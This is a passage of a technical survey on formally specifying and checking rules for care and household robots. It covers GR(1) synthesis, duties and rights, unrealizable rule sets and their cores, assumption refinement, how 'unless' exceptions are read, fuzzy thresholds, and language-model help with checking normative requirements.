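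$GF\,p$ means that $p$ is true infinitely often. Under the formula, if the environment makes each $p$ true infinitely often (the assumption), the robot must make each $q$ true infinitely often (the guarantee). A complete specification also gives each side starting conditions and rules for single steps.

The curtain rules without a deadline fit this pattern. Here $p$ is "the user is dressed", $q$ is "no request is waiting", and the privacy rule is one of the robot's step rules. The specification is realizable because the robot can open the curtains the next time the user is dressed. A 30-minute deadline also fits, but as a step rule with a counter for the time left.

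With one assumption and one guarantee, the states from which the robot wins are

$$\nu Z.\;\mu Y.\;\nu X.\;\bigl((q \land \mathrm{Pre}(Z)) \lor \mathrm{Pre}(Y) \lor (\neg p \land \mathrm{Pre}(X))\bigr).$$

The symbol $\nu$ marks a calculation that starts with all states and shrinks, like the one for the curtain game. The symbol $\mu$ marks one that starts with none and grows. Each of the three alternatives in the brackets has its own job:

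- $q \land \mathrm{Pre}(Z)$ covers states in which no request is waiting and the robot can carry on winning.
- $\mathrm{Pre}(Y)$ adds states from which the robot can get one step closer to having no request waiting.
- $\neg p \land \mathrm{Pre}(X)$ lets the robot wait while the user is undressed. If that lasts for ever, the assumption is false and the robot owes nothing more.

With more guarantees, the calculation cycles through them. Bloem and colleagues show that it takes at most on the order of $mnN^2$ steps, where $N$ is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of them. $N$ grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it can still be enormous, but the method avoids the second exponential. They used it on industrial hardware designs, including the circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection on a chip.

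A robot can also satisfy a formula containing an "if" by making the assumption false, because the whole formula is then true even if the robot doesn't deliver the guarantee. Suppose a dressing robot has to answer requests for the curtains, on the assumption that the user is dressed again and again. It could ignore the requests and still satisfy the formula by never handing over the jacket. The privacy rule would still apply, because in the version of GR(1) used for robots, a robot must follow its own step rules as long as the environment keeps to its starting conditions and step rules.

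Conner and colleagues test for this loophole by replacing the robot's duties with an impossible goal. If the robot can still win, it must be doing so by making an assumption false. They also found realizable strategies that led their robots into loops where they could no longer reach the intended goal, and they recommend checking every strategy before putting it on a robot. Designers of care robots should be especially wary of assumptions about things the robot helps the user to do, such as dressing, eating or getting out of bed.

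### Duties and rights

Designers may also want the robot to keep certain options open while it fulfils its duties. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2023) calls such an option the robot's right. For example, while the robot carries out its duty to clean a series of rooms, it must be able to recharge its battery if it chooses.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular hallway with a charging station near the entrance. The robot can reach room A in either direction. If it goes past the station, it has enough power left after cleaning to return and recharge. If it goes the other way, it cleans the room just as well but then lacks the power to reach the station. Both routes fulfil the robot's duty to clean, but only the one past the station preserves its right to recharge.

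Write $\varphi_d$ for the duties and $\varphi_r$ for the rights. A strategy is right-aware if it meets two conditions for everything the environment may do:

1. The resulting play fulfils $\varphi_d$.
2. At every point in the play before the robot stops, there is a strategy for continuing from there that fulfils both $\varphi_d$ and $\varphi_r$.

A right is a much stronger requirement than permission. The rule set permits the robot to recharge if a single obedient trace contains recharging, even one in which the user is unusually helpful. The robot has a right to recharge only if it can do so from any situation it reaches, however the environment behaves, and still complete its duties.

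The first stage of the algorithm finds all the states from which the robot can guarantee both the duties and the rights. The second looks for a strategy that fulfils the duties without leaving that set. In the hallway, the set excludes states from which the robot cannot reach the charging station, so the second stage picks the route past the station. Because the program keeps the results of the first stage, the robot can switch to exercising its right at any moment without calculating a strategy from scratch.

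A right-aware strategy exists exactly when the robot could guarantee duties and rights together from the start. Using a temporal logic for tasks that end, Zhu and De Giacomo prove that deciding whether one exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for duties alone. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete when duties and rights are added while the robot is working, as users of a household robot would constantly do.

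In a home, the options worth protecting often belong to the user. A user who has agreed to be dressed should be able to stop halfway and sit down. The ordinary game already covers that case, because saying stop is the user's move, and the robot then has a duty to release the garment and back away within a few seconds. A winning strategy has to avoid every position from which the robot could not back away in time, such as one with the user's arm caught in a twisted sleeve. The robot's own rights are useful for things no user would think to request. For example, while it fetches a saucepan, it might have to keep enough charge to return to its station.

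## Finding out why a rule set is unrealizable

A failed realizability check shows that no strategy lets the robot always comply, but the rule writers still have to find out why. Only two rules out of a hundred may clash, or every rule may be sensible but the writers forgot to state what conditions can be assumed when the robot starts up. Chakraborty and colleagues ran into both problems in their November 2026 study of robot-assisted dressing.

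### A dressing robot's rules in NASA's notation

Two researchers wrote the rules in the notation of FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. A FRET rule is a stylised English sentence with fixed slots for the condition, the timing and the response. An expert on dressing robots and an expert on FRET checked every rule.

Some of the 146 requirements were split and others merged, which left 117 rules. For example, one requirement about a user who blocks the robot's path became three rules: pause the arm and remind the user to keep still, alert a user who moves out of range, and make an emergency stop. The first was identical to a rule derived from a different hazard. Of the 117 rules, 82 either require an immediate response or require one thing to come before another, and only ten set a time limit.

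FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic automatically. In FRET's notation, the requirement to take corrective action "in a timely manner" became:

> Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied

Write $c$ for "corrective action is required" and $a$ for "the robot has applied it". $X$ means "at the next step", and $F_{[0,30]}$ means "at some point from now until 30 steps later". The translation is

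$$G\bigl((\neg c \land X c) \rightarrow X F_{[0,30]}\,a\bigr) \;\land\; \bigl(c \rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,a\bigr).$$

The first half covers a need that arises while the robot is working, and the second covers a need that already exists at the start.

The researchers had to make several choices in the translation. The number they used for "timely" depended on the situation, and in another rule the same word became five clock ticks. The formula counts steps, so it matches the English only if each step lasts one second.

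The effect of the word "Upon" is easier to miss. It triggers the rule only when $c$ changes from false to true. If the robot applies a correction after ten seconds and the correction fails, $c$ stays true, and the rule doesn't require a second attempt until the need has gone away and come back. "Whenever" would trigger the rule at every step at which the need exists. "Immediately" means at the same step as the trigger, which doesn't show that a real arm can stop without delay.

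### What the check found

FRET uses a solver called Kind 2 to check realizability. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted their rules into six categories of human-robot teamwork and checked each category separately.

| Category | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | four groups of rules fail at the first step; two groups timed out; the solver crashed on another |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | two conflicts about confirming commands; failures at the first step |
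| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | three failures at the first step; several timeouts |
| Control and coordination | 10 | several failures at the first step |
| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | no fault found |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | no fault found |

The failures at the first step come from missing assumptions about the starting state. For example, another of the study's rules requires correct dressing before the task counts as complete. If the model lets the environment control whether the task is complete, the environment can make it complete at the first step, which breaks the rule before the robot has done anything. To prevent this, the designer has to state that the task is incomplete when the robot starts. Because failures of this kind appeared in four of the six categories, the researchers concluded that they had badly underspecified the robot's starting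 state. They left the repair to future work.

The conflicts about confirming commands involve three rules:

1. If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately.
2. If the spoken command is incomplete, the robot must use several input channels before confirming it.
3. If background noise drowns out the user, the robot must use several input channels before confirming the command.

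If the user mumbles half an order, the command is both ambiguous and incomplete. Rule 1 requires the robot to confirm at that step, but rule 2 forbids it to confirm until it has also used, say, the touch screen. Rule 3 conflicts with rule 1 in the same way.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing rule 1 with a rule that the robot must use several channels before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They ran the check again with this wording but do not report the result, so it is unclear whether the change removed every conflict. The new rule is also weaker than it needs to be. In FRET's logic, "first this, then that" holds if "that" never happens, so a robot that never confirms an ambiguous command obeys the rule. Adding a deadline would make confirmation mandatory, for example by requiring the robot to use a second channel and then confirm, both within ten seconds.

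Rules 2 and 3 originally required the robot to comply more than 90% of the time. Ten of the 117 rules include a probability, but the realizability check ignores these probabilities. When a rule sets a minimum like this one, the check treats it as requiring compliance every time, which could produce conflicts that the original rules do not have. That did not happen here, because a robot that must always confirm immediately can never use several channels first. Only tests on the robot can establish whether the cameras detect 90% of possible collisions, as another rule requires.

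Checking the categories separately leaves a larger gap, because it cannot detect conflicts between rules in different categories, such as a safety rule and a communication rule. There is reason to expect such conflicts, because one hazard in the study, concerning unclear commands, produced three rules in three different categories.

### Narrowing the search to a few rules

Before it calls the solver, FRET splits the rules into connected groups, using a method that *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) introduced for it. Rules about unrelated actions can't conflict with each other. If one group concerns only the curtains and another only phone calls, the robot can follow a winning strategy for each at the same time. Any fault must therefore lie within a single group, and the solver works on smaller problems.

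The split is safe only if the rules include every physical link between actions. Staying with a fallen person and taking a pan off the hob look unrelated until somebody adds a rule that the robot can be in only one room at a time. That rule involves both actions, so it joins the two groups.

A group can still contain dozens of rules. Raman and Kress-Gazit narrow the cause to a minimal core, a set of rules that is unrealizable by itself but becomes realizable if any one rule is removed. Their simplest method removes one rule at a time and repeats the realizability check. If the remaining rules are still unrealizable, the rule stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. The rules left at the end form a core. *Spectra* (2019), a language and toolset for writing such specifications, computes a core in a similar way and highlights its rules in the editor.

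The method is simple enough to do by hand. Here are six rules for a robot in a flat where the bedroom opens only onto the hall. The robot controls the hall light and can move between any two rooms in half a minute.

1. When the breathing monitor sounds its alarm, the robot must be at the bedside within a minute.
2. At night, the robot may move in the hall only while the hall light is on.
3. The hall light must be off while the user is asleep.
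4. At night, the robot must stay out of the bedroom until the breathing monitor sounds its alarm.
5. When the user presses the call button by the bed, the robot must be at the bedside within a minute.
6. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.

The full set is unrealizable. Removing the rules in order gives this result:

| Rule removed | Rules that remain | Still unrealizable? | What happens to the rule |
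|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | stays out |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | stays out |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | yes | stays out |
| 4 | 5, 6 | no | goes back |
| 5 | 4, 6 | no | goes back |
| 6 | 4, 5 | yes | stays out |

The core consists of rules 4 and 5. A user who presses the call button on a quiet night summons the robot to a room it may not enter.

Starting from the other end gives a different core. Rules 6 and 5 stay out, because the first four rules are unrealizable without them. If the monitor sounds its alarm at two in the morning and the user sleeps through it, the robot must cross the hall, may not cross it in the dark, and may not switch on the light. All four rules are necessary for this conflict:

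- Without rule 1, the robot has no reason to go to the bedroom.
- Without rule 2, it can cross the hall in the dark.
- Without rule 3, it can switch on the light.
- Without rule 4, it can spend the whole night at the bedside.

The last of these is easy to overlook, since rule 4 explicitly allows the robot to enter during an alarm.

A rule set can therefore have several cores, and Raman and Kress-Gazit note that the order of removal affects which core their method finds. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give an example with two cores and point out that the designer has to resolve both. Repairing one core can also create another. If the writers change rule 4 so that the call button also lets the robot into the bedroom, rules 4 and 5 no longer clash. But a user can press the button and then doze off, which leaves the robot stuck in front of a dark hall. The new core consists of rules 2, 3, 4 and 5, so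 the whole check is worth repeating after each repair.

A core contains only the robot's rules, and the method takes the assumptions as given. When the fault is a missing assumption, as in most of the failures in the dressing study, every rule in the core may be reasonable.

### How the environment can force a breach

The core identifies the rules involved but not the events that bring them into conflict. Those events are in a counterstrategy, a strategy for the environment that defeats the robot whatever the robot does. For the four rules about the night alarm, the counterstrategy is a fixed script in which it is night, the user stays asleep, and the alarm sounds at two. Raman and Kress-Gazit call such a script a countertrace. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read because the events do not depend on the robot's choices.

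Some counterstrategies cannot be reduced to a script because they depend on what the robot does. The contrary user in the previous section, for example, gets dressed only if the robot has announced that the curtains will stay closed. Such a counterstrategy branches at every choice the robot makes and can become too large to read. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore let people explore it by playing the robot in a game. Their example has two orders, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". The simulated person walks into the kitchen, and when the player tries to follow, the program blocks the move and displays the order to avoid the kitchen. A carer with no training in logic could learn a good deal from playing this game.

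Whether the robot loses by deadlock or by livelock also helps to locate the fault. The kitchen example is a livelock, because the robot can keep moving but never reaches the person it is supposed to follow.

Another of their examples ends in deadlock. A robot patrols a house, carries hazardous items to the porch and puts them down there. It may be on the porch only if it is carrying something. When it sees a person, it must stay with them and radio for help. If a person appears just as the robot arrives on the porch with an item, the robot puts the item down and must then leave the porch, but it must also stay with the person. An older analysis of this example highlighted every starting condition and step-by-step rule, whereas the core contains only a few of them.

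To explain a deadlock, a program needs to examine only the step at which the robot gets stuck. To explain a livelock, it has to look ahead a chosen number of steps, and if that number is too small, the explanation can leave out a rule that contributes to the conflict. Raman and Kress-Gazit show this with the livelock example from the previous section, in which a person can keep the robot from its goal at the far end of the workspace. If the program looks eight steps ahead or fewer, its explanation includes only the floor plan, because the robot could not reach the far end that quickly even in an empty building. With nine or more steps, the explanation includes the rule about people. Removing rules one at a time avoids this problem but requires a separate realizability check for every rule, which is slow for a rule set on which even single checks time out.

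Livelock can occur only if some duty has no deadline, so the rules about the flat can lead only to deadlock.

### Asking less of the robot or assuming more about the user

There are two ways to make an unrealizable rule set realizable. One is to weaken what the robot must do, usually by adding an exception, such as allowing the hall light to come on during an alarm. The other is to strengthen the assumptions about the environment, which removes some of its moves from the game.

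Programs can propose new assumptions. Most of them take a counterstrategy, find an assumption that rules it out, and repeat until the robot can win. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) describes one way to find the assumption. The program writes one formula for what happens in a play that the robot loses and another for what the rules in the core require. The two formulas contradict each other, so it can compute an interpolant, a statement that follows from the first formula, contradicts the second, and uses only terms that appear in both. The interpolant is a short reason for the failure, and its negation is a candidate assumption.

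In the flat, the rules fail when the breathing monitor sounds its alarm at night while the user is asleep. Negating this condition gives the assumption that the alarm never sounds then. This assumption makes the first four rules realizable, but it is absurd because the monitor is there to watch over a sleeping user. The program has no information about the monitor's purpose, so somebody has to read each suggestion before accepting it.

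DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, concede that revisions made without the user may miss what the user wanted, and their software explains each revision in plain language. They describe a robot that has to visit two rooms and avoid the door between them when it is closed. A heavy robot may be unable to stop in time if the door closes just in front of it, so the revision adds the assumption "The door must not close if within 1 meter of it." Whoever runs the building can make this true by fitting a sensor that holds the door open.

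No such device exists for a patient. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that the controller can enforce its guarantees, whereas the assumptions only describe how the environment is expected to behave. In the curtain game, the rules became realizable on the assumption that the user will be dressed at some point within 20 minutes of a request. This is formally a statement about the environment, but in practice it sets a time limit for a person who has not agreed to it and may not know about it. Someone with stiff hands may need 40 minutes, and someone else may decide to go back to bed. The people for whom the robot was built, those who find dressing hardest, are the most likely to miss the limit.

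If a proof assumes that the user will be dressed within 20 minutes and the user is not, the proof no longer covers anything the robot does. From then on, a strategy counts as correct even if it opens the curtains in front of an undressed user. An assumption with no deadline, such as that the user will always eventually be dressed again, keeps the privacy rule in force because it never fails at a particular moment.

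The designer can fix this by specifying what the robot should do when the assumption fails. For example, if the user has not been dressed at any time in those 20 minutes, the request could lapse, and the robot could say so and offer to try again later. The designer then no longer needs the assumption, because the robot either opens the curtains at the first step at which the user is dressed or, if there is no such step, no longer has a duty to open them. An assumption about a patient's behaviour can thus show the designer where the robot's duty is too strict.

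Some assumptions about people are harmless because they rule out only what nobody can do, such as being in the bedroom and the kitchen at once. But predictions about what a user will choose or manage to do need a fallback.

### How a robot can win without doing its job

A realizable rule set can still produce a useless robot, because the robot may satisfy the specification by making an assumption false, as in the example of the jacket it never hands over. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) therefore accepts an assumption only if the system cannot make it false. A specification is called well-separated if it never allows the robot to make its assumptions false. The impossible-goal test described in the previous section identifies specifications that are not well-separated.

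Conner and colleagues studied the problem in September 2026 on synthesized supervisors, which are automatically generated programs that choose a robot's next action. Their four test domains were a coffee maker, a puzzle about ferrying a goat, a wolf and some corn across two rivers, a simulated robot that carries butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table, and a quadcopter that flies through gates. None of these is a care task. The simulated delivery comes closest to what a care robot does, but it involves no people.

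The environment could make every action fail, including driving to the kitchen, so no strategy can guarantee a delivery unless the designer adds an assumption about the environment or weakens the goal. The study compared these two approaches.

Their first design assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Let $a$ mean that the robot starts to drive and $d$ that the drive is reported as completed. The assumption is

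$$GF(a \rightarrow X d).$$

The assumption is that, again and again, there is a step at which the robot either does not start to drive or drives successfully. But the delivery robot has to log each failure before it tries again, and it does not start to drive during the logging step. These logging steps are enough to satisfy the assumption, so the environment can make every drive fail without violating it, which makes the specification unrealizable.

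The obvious repair is to replace $a$ with a flag $p$ that goes up when the robot starts to drive and comes down only when a drive succeeds:

$$GF(p \rightarrow X d).$$

Logging a failure no longer satisfies the assumption, because the flag is still up. The specification becomes realizable, but the robot can now exploit the flag. In one strategy, the robot stops driving while the flag is up and repeatedly tries to put an item down. Since it never starts a drive, no drive can succeed, so the assumption stays false forever and the robot no longer has to deliver anything.

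The researchers found this with an auditor, a program that treats the finished strategy as a map of states and moves and checks it for dead ends, breaches of the agreed order of actions and reports, and traps, which are loops from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. For the delivery task with the flag, they ran the synthesis 44 times, using two action encodings and 22 variable orders. In every run, the specification was realizable and the strategy contained a trap.

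The second design weakens the goal instead of assuming success. It requires that, again and again, either the robot has finished the job or one of its actions has failed. This design passed the audit and yielded a working supervisor in all six comparisons across the four domains, as long as the researchers left out the flag. But the robot is certain to finish only if the failures stop, so a robot that never stops dropping the butter still satisfies the specification. The audit does not catch this because the goal remains reachable from every state, even if the robot never reaches it.

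The test for well-separation and the audit do not always agree:

| Task and design | Well-separated? | Audit of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with failures, flag | no | passed |
| River crossing, flag | no | passed |
| Delivery, flag | no | trap in every run |
| Delivery, weakened goal | only after a rewording | passed |
| Quadcopter, flag | no | trap |

If a specification is not well-separated, the robot can force its environment to violate the assumptions, but the solver may pick a strategy that doesn't do this, as it did for the coffee maker. The delivery task with the weakened goal was a false alarm, because the test drops the robot's own rules, including the one that stops it from picking up a second item while carrying the first. When Conner and colleagues reworded six assumptions about carrying, the specification passed the test and the solver produced the same strategy.

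The test result also depends on what the designer includes in the model. For example, a specification may assume that the user will be dressed within 20 minutes. If the model treats dressing as something the user does alone, the robot cannot prevent it, and the specification passes. The test reveals the loophole if the model includes that the user needs the robot to hold the jacket.

Conner and colleagues also tried to close the loophole by adding a duty to keep retrying while the flag is up. For the delivery task, the solver returned the same strategy, which still contained the trap. They had written the new duty as a long-run goal, and a false assumption releases the robot from all its long-run goals. That reason wouldn't apply to a step-by-step rule about when to retry and when to give up, but they leave that design for others to test.

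A dressing robot could have the same problem if its designers assume that a user who is asked often enough will eventually answer. Suppose the robot needs an answer before it can start, but asks only once and gets no reply. The user then has no question left to answer, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to get the user dressed. A rule that the robot must repeat the question within five minutes or call a carer would prevent this, because the robot has to meet that deadline even if the user never answers.

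## Exceptions: writing "unless" into a rule

When a check finds two clashing rules, the rule writers can often remove the clash by narrowing one of them. In the curtain game, the exception "unless the user is undressed" meant that the duty to open the curtains on request no longer applied when the user was undressed.

Townsend and colleagues' full curtain rule adds a second exception, "unless the user is highly distressed". Feng and colleagues suggest one person who might need this exception, a claustrophobic patient who insists on having the curtains open while being dressed.

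| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot does after a request |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | opens the curtains |
| no | yes | opens the curtains |
| yes | no | leaves them closed and explains why |
| yes | yes | opens the curtains |

In the bottom row, the second exception restores the duty that the first removed, so a separate privacy rule would need the same exception for distress.

### What "unless" means

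People who hear "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" will probably conclude that the robot keeps the curtains closed when the user is undressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that the sentence only suggests this. They use a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, under which a suggestion is not part of a sentence's meaning if the speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction. Here, the speaker could add "and if the user is undressed, it depends on how distressed they are" without contradicting the original sentence.

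They therefore adopt the definition given by the logician W. V. O. Quine:

$$\varphi \text{ unless } \psi \;=\; \neg\psi \rightarrow \varphi$$

This is equivalent to "$\varphi$ or $\psi$, or both". It has the odd consequence that the two halves can swap places, so that "the curtains open unless the user is undressed" means the same as "the user is undressed unless the curtains open". Adding "in which case $\chi$" makes the order matter again, because the rule then also covers what happens when $\psi$ is true:

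$$(\neg\psi \rightarrow \varphi) \land (\psi \rightarrow \chi)$$

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* objects to treating "unless" as "or" because a rule with two exceptions can then be translated in ways that impose different duties. An example for a shared room is "open the curtains unless the user is undressed, unless the roommate is asleep". With $p$ for opening, $q$ for undressed and $r$ for asleep, this can become $p \lor q \lor r$ or $(p \lor q) \land (p \lor r)$. If the user is dressed and the roommate is asleep, the robot has no duty under the first formula but must open the curtains under the second. This is an ambiguity rather than the logical inconsistency the paper describes, and it disappears once somebody specifies how the clauses group together.

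The paper's remedy is to replace "unless" with an ordered list: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them. This list produces the same decisions about the curtains as Troquard and colleagues' translation, so the choice between "or" and "else if" makes no practical difference for this rule.

How a chain of exceptions is grouped does make a difference, and here the published methods disagree. Let $C_0$ be a rule's trigger and $O_0$ its ordinary response. The first exception has the condition $C_1$ and the response $O_1$, and the second has $C_2$ and $O_2$. Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it:

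$$\begin{aligned}
C_0 \land \neg C_1 &\rightarrow O_0\\
C_0 \land C_1 \land \neg C_2 &\rightarrow O_1\\
C_0 \land C_1 \land C_2 &\rightarrow O_2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $C_2$ matters only if $C_1$ is also true. In N-Check, Feng and colleagues instead let each exception qualify everything to its left:

$$\begin{aligned}
C_0 \land \neg C_1 \land \neg C_2 &\rightarrow O_0\\
C_0 \land C_1 \land \neg C_2 &\rightarrow O_1\\
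C_0 \land C_2 &\rightarrow O_2
\end{aligned}$$

If more than one condition is true, the last one takes precedence. Calinescu and colleagues describe SLEEC rules in the same way. This version can be written as an ordered list that starts with the last condition: if $C_2$ then $O_2$, else if $C_1$ then $O_1$, else $O_0$.

The two versions can differ only when $C_1$ is false and $C_2$ is true. In the full curtain rule, this means the user is dressed but highly distressed. In that case, both versions have the robot open the curtains. The versions do differ in the shared room if the rule is that the robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed, unless the roommate is asleep, in which case it also leaves them closed.

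| User undressed? | Roommate asleep? | Nested exceptions | Last true condition wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | open | open |
| no | yes | open | leave closed |
| yes | no | leave closed | leave closed |
| yes | yes | leave closed | leave closed |

With nested exceptions, a dressed user's request wakes the roommate, but nesting works better for other rules. Suppose the distress clause told the robot to open the curtains halfway, as a compromise between privacy and relief. If the robot follows the last true condition, it opens the curtains only halfway for a distressed user who is fully dressed and doesn't need the privacy.

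Rule writers can avoid the problem by spelling out each condition. They can write "unless the user is undressed or the roommate is asleep", or begin a final clause with "unless the user is undressed and highly distressed". Both wordings work under either reading. Otherwise, a team that checks its rules with N-Check and then uses Troquard and colleagues' translation to run them on the robot may have checked a different rule from the one the robot follows.

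### From a rule to an order

After this translation, the curtain rule is an ordinary formula that standard software can reason with. Let $a$ mean that the user asks for the curtains to be opened, $d$ that the user is dressed and $h$ that the user is highly distressed. Let $o$ and $n$ stand for obligations to open and not to open the curtains, and $s$ for an obligation to explain. Then the rule is

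$$(a \land d \rightarrow o) \land (a \land \neg d \land \neg h \rightarrow n \land s) \land (a \land \neg d \land h \rightarrow o).$$

The robot adds what it has sensed to the rules and works out which obligations follow. From $a$, $\neg d$ and $\neg h$ it derives $n$ and $s$, so it leaves the curtains closed and explains why. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This should matter little for a few dozen household rules.

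Missing information is more of a problem. If the robot has only the user's request on record, the formula implies that it must either open the curtains or leave them closed, but does not determine which. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in two logic programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming, which treat any fact not on record as false. From the request alone, the program derives that the user is neither dressed nor highly distressed, so the robot leaves the curtains closed.

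This default protects the user's privacy only because the programmer chose to record "dressed". If the program recorded "undressed" instead, the same missing information would lead it to open the curtains.

### A person who cannot assent

ALMI's fall rule, R3, treats a missing answer as a "no", which could be fatal. If the person on the floor does not assent, the rule imposes a four-minute ban on calling for help. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the call when it is most urgent. It also does not require the robot to call once the ban ends.

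Calinescu and colleagues found this fault by checking whether the rules still let the robot summon help for an unresponsive person. Their repair extends the condition, so that the ban applies only if the person does not assent and is responsive. (They also cut the ban to one minute because of its clash with the smoke alarm rule.)

| Person on the floor | Original R3 | Repaired R3 |
|---|---|---|
| assents | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
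| responds but does not assent | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| does not respond | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

The repair needs a new measure, userResponsive, so the robot needs a new ability. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception model to check for a response.

That model will sometimes be wrong. A deaf person, or someone who has lost their speech after a stroke, may be fully conscious but not answer, and the robot will then call for help that they might have refused. If the model mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, it will classify an unconscious person as responsive but not assenting, so the robot must wait a minute and has no duty to call afterwards. The second mistake is far worse, so designers should have the robot treat a doubtful answer as no answer.

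Timing is also a problem. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the robot reads a rule's measures when the trigger occurs, but when its camera first detects someone on the floor, it has not yet asked them anything. The rule writers could use a later trigger, such as the end of a short period for asking, if another rule makes the robot ask promptly. They would also need a rule for someone who refuses help and then loses consciousness, because the repaired R3 does not require the robot to check again.

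An exception works only as reliably as the robot can detect its condition. It is also easy to leave out when turning the rule into software. Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot would enforce the repaired rule by blocking the call unless the person assents, but they don't mention responsiveness there. This is probably just loose wording, but a programmer who followed it would recreate the original fault.

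### Conditions that come in degrees

"Undressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree, but the curtain rule treats each as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to give each condition a score.

The user defines "dressed" by scoring types of clothing and choosing a threshold. In the paper's example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, nightwear 0.8 and a dress 1, and the threshold is 0.8. The robot adds up the highest score from each category, so extra socks add nothing. A shirt and trousers total 0.9, which counts as dressed, but one sock and a hat total only 0.23. The paper's step-by-step procedure doesn't quite match its formula, because the procedure adds each distinct score only once. Under that procedure, a user who rated tops and trousers at 0.5 each would count as undressed while wearing both.

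The distress score combines age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading can belong partly to one grade and partly to the next. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate of 153 is medium and anything above 180 is high, so a rate halfway between is half medium and half high. A table of rules assigns low, medium or high distress, worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, to each combination of grades. If $D_i$ is the value that rule $i$ assigns and $w_i$ is how well the readings fit that rule, judged by the reading that fits worst, the score is the weighted average

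$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The example user scores 0.635, above the 0.6 threshold for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. If only the rules for medium and high distress apply, this score means that medium has 55% of the weight and high has 45%, since $0.55 \times 0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.635$. One might call such a user rather distressed. With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between the values for medium and high distress, the curtains would stay closed.

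Even with scores, there is a sharp line between opening the curtains and leaving them closed, because someone has to choose the threshold. Whoever sets it decides in advance how much distress outweighs privacy, although the paper presents its method as a way for the robot to resolve an ethical dilemma.

The readings are also a poor guide to distress. The medium range for heart rate, 90 to 153 beats per minute, is 50% to 85% of a maximum of 180, which is the usual target range for exercise. A resting user with a heart rate of 150 would count as medium. A fever raises both temperature and heart rate, so an undressed user with flu might count as highly distressed. The paper works through one example and reports no trial with users.

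Rule writers can express matters of degree without fuzzy logic. N-Check treats every measure as a number, so an exception can begin "unless the distress score is above 60" and the checker can analyse it like any other exception. An ethicist or a carer can then see the threshold in the rule and question it.

### How rule writers repaired the faults

Feng and colleagues recorded how the rule writers handled the faults that N-Check found in its nine rule sets. The writers made 87 changes to rules to deal with 63 faults.

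| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a rule | 52 | 60% |
| Refined a rule | 20 | 23% |
| Deleted a rule | 9 | 10% |
| Merged rules | 6 | 7% |

Writing an exception into an existing rule is a way of refining it. These figures may understate the role of exceptions in resolving conflicts, because more than half of the faults were insufficiencies, which are naturally fixed by adding a new rule. Feng and colleagues describe the rule writers as merging and refining rules to resolve situational conflicts. One project, which teaches self-driving cars to give way to emergency vehicles, also accounts for 20 of the 52 added rules. Without it, additions make up about half of the changes.

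The rule writers also defined 15 new events or measures, about one for every four faults. Like userResponsive, these may require the system to sense or do something new. To repair the dressing robot's rules, the rule writers refined one rule and added one definition. They classed one case in the system that monitors drivers' attention as too complex.

The participants could usually see what was wrong from N-Check's explanations, but they asked for a method of resolving faults and for suggested repairs.

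### Help from language models

Rule checkers match events only by name, so they miss conflicts that a human reader would notice. For example, when a robot's battery is low, one rule might require it to mute its notifications and another to send the user a warning. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to find hidden relations like this one between a robot's events or between its measures. The model had to justify each answer before giving it, which seemed to make its answers more consistent. A program then removed answers that contradicted one another.

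An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the remaining 103 relations, which came from the same nine rule sets, and accepted 53. With these added, the checker found 13 new faults, of which six were vacuous conflicts and seven were redundancies. None involved the two care robots, DressAssist and ALMI. The model proposed no relations for DressAssist, and the reviewers accepted five for ALMI.

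A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but people would still need to review its answers. If they wrongly accept that two events can never happen together, the checker may report a conflict that does not exist. If they wrongly accept that two conditions can never hold together, the checker will skip situations where a real conflict could arise. The method also only finds faults, so people have to repair them.

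*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain conflicts and propose repairs. In one example, a rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is below 2. The model checker FDR reports this conflict as a fall, two readings of emergency level 1 and a series of clock ticks. The language model receives this report, the rules, their formal translation and a description of the robot. It returns a plain account of the situation and two suggested repairs, with reasons.

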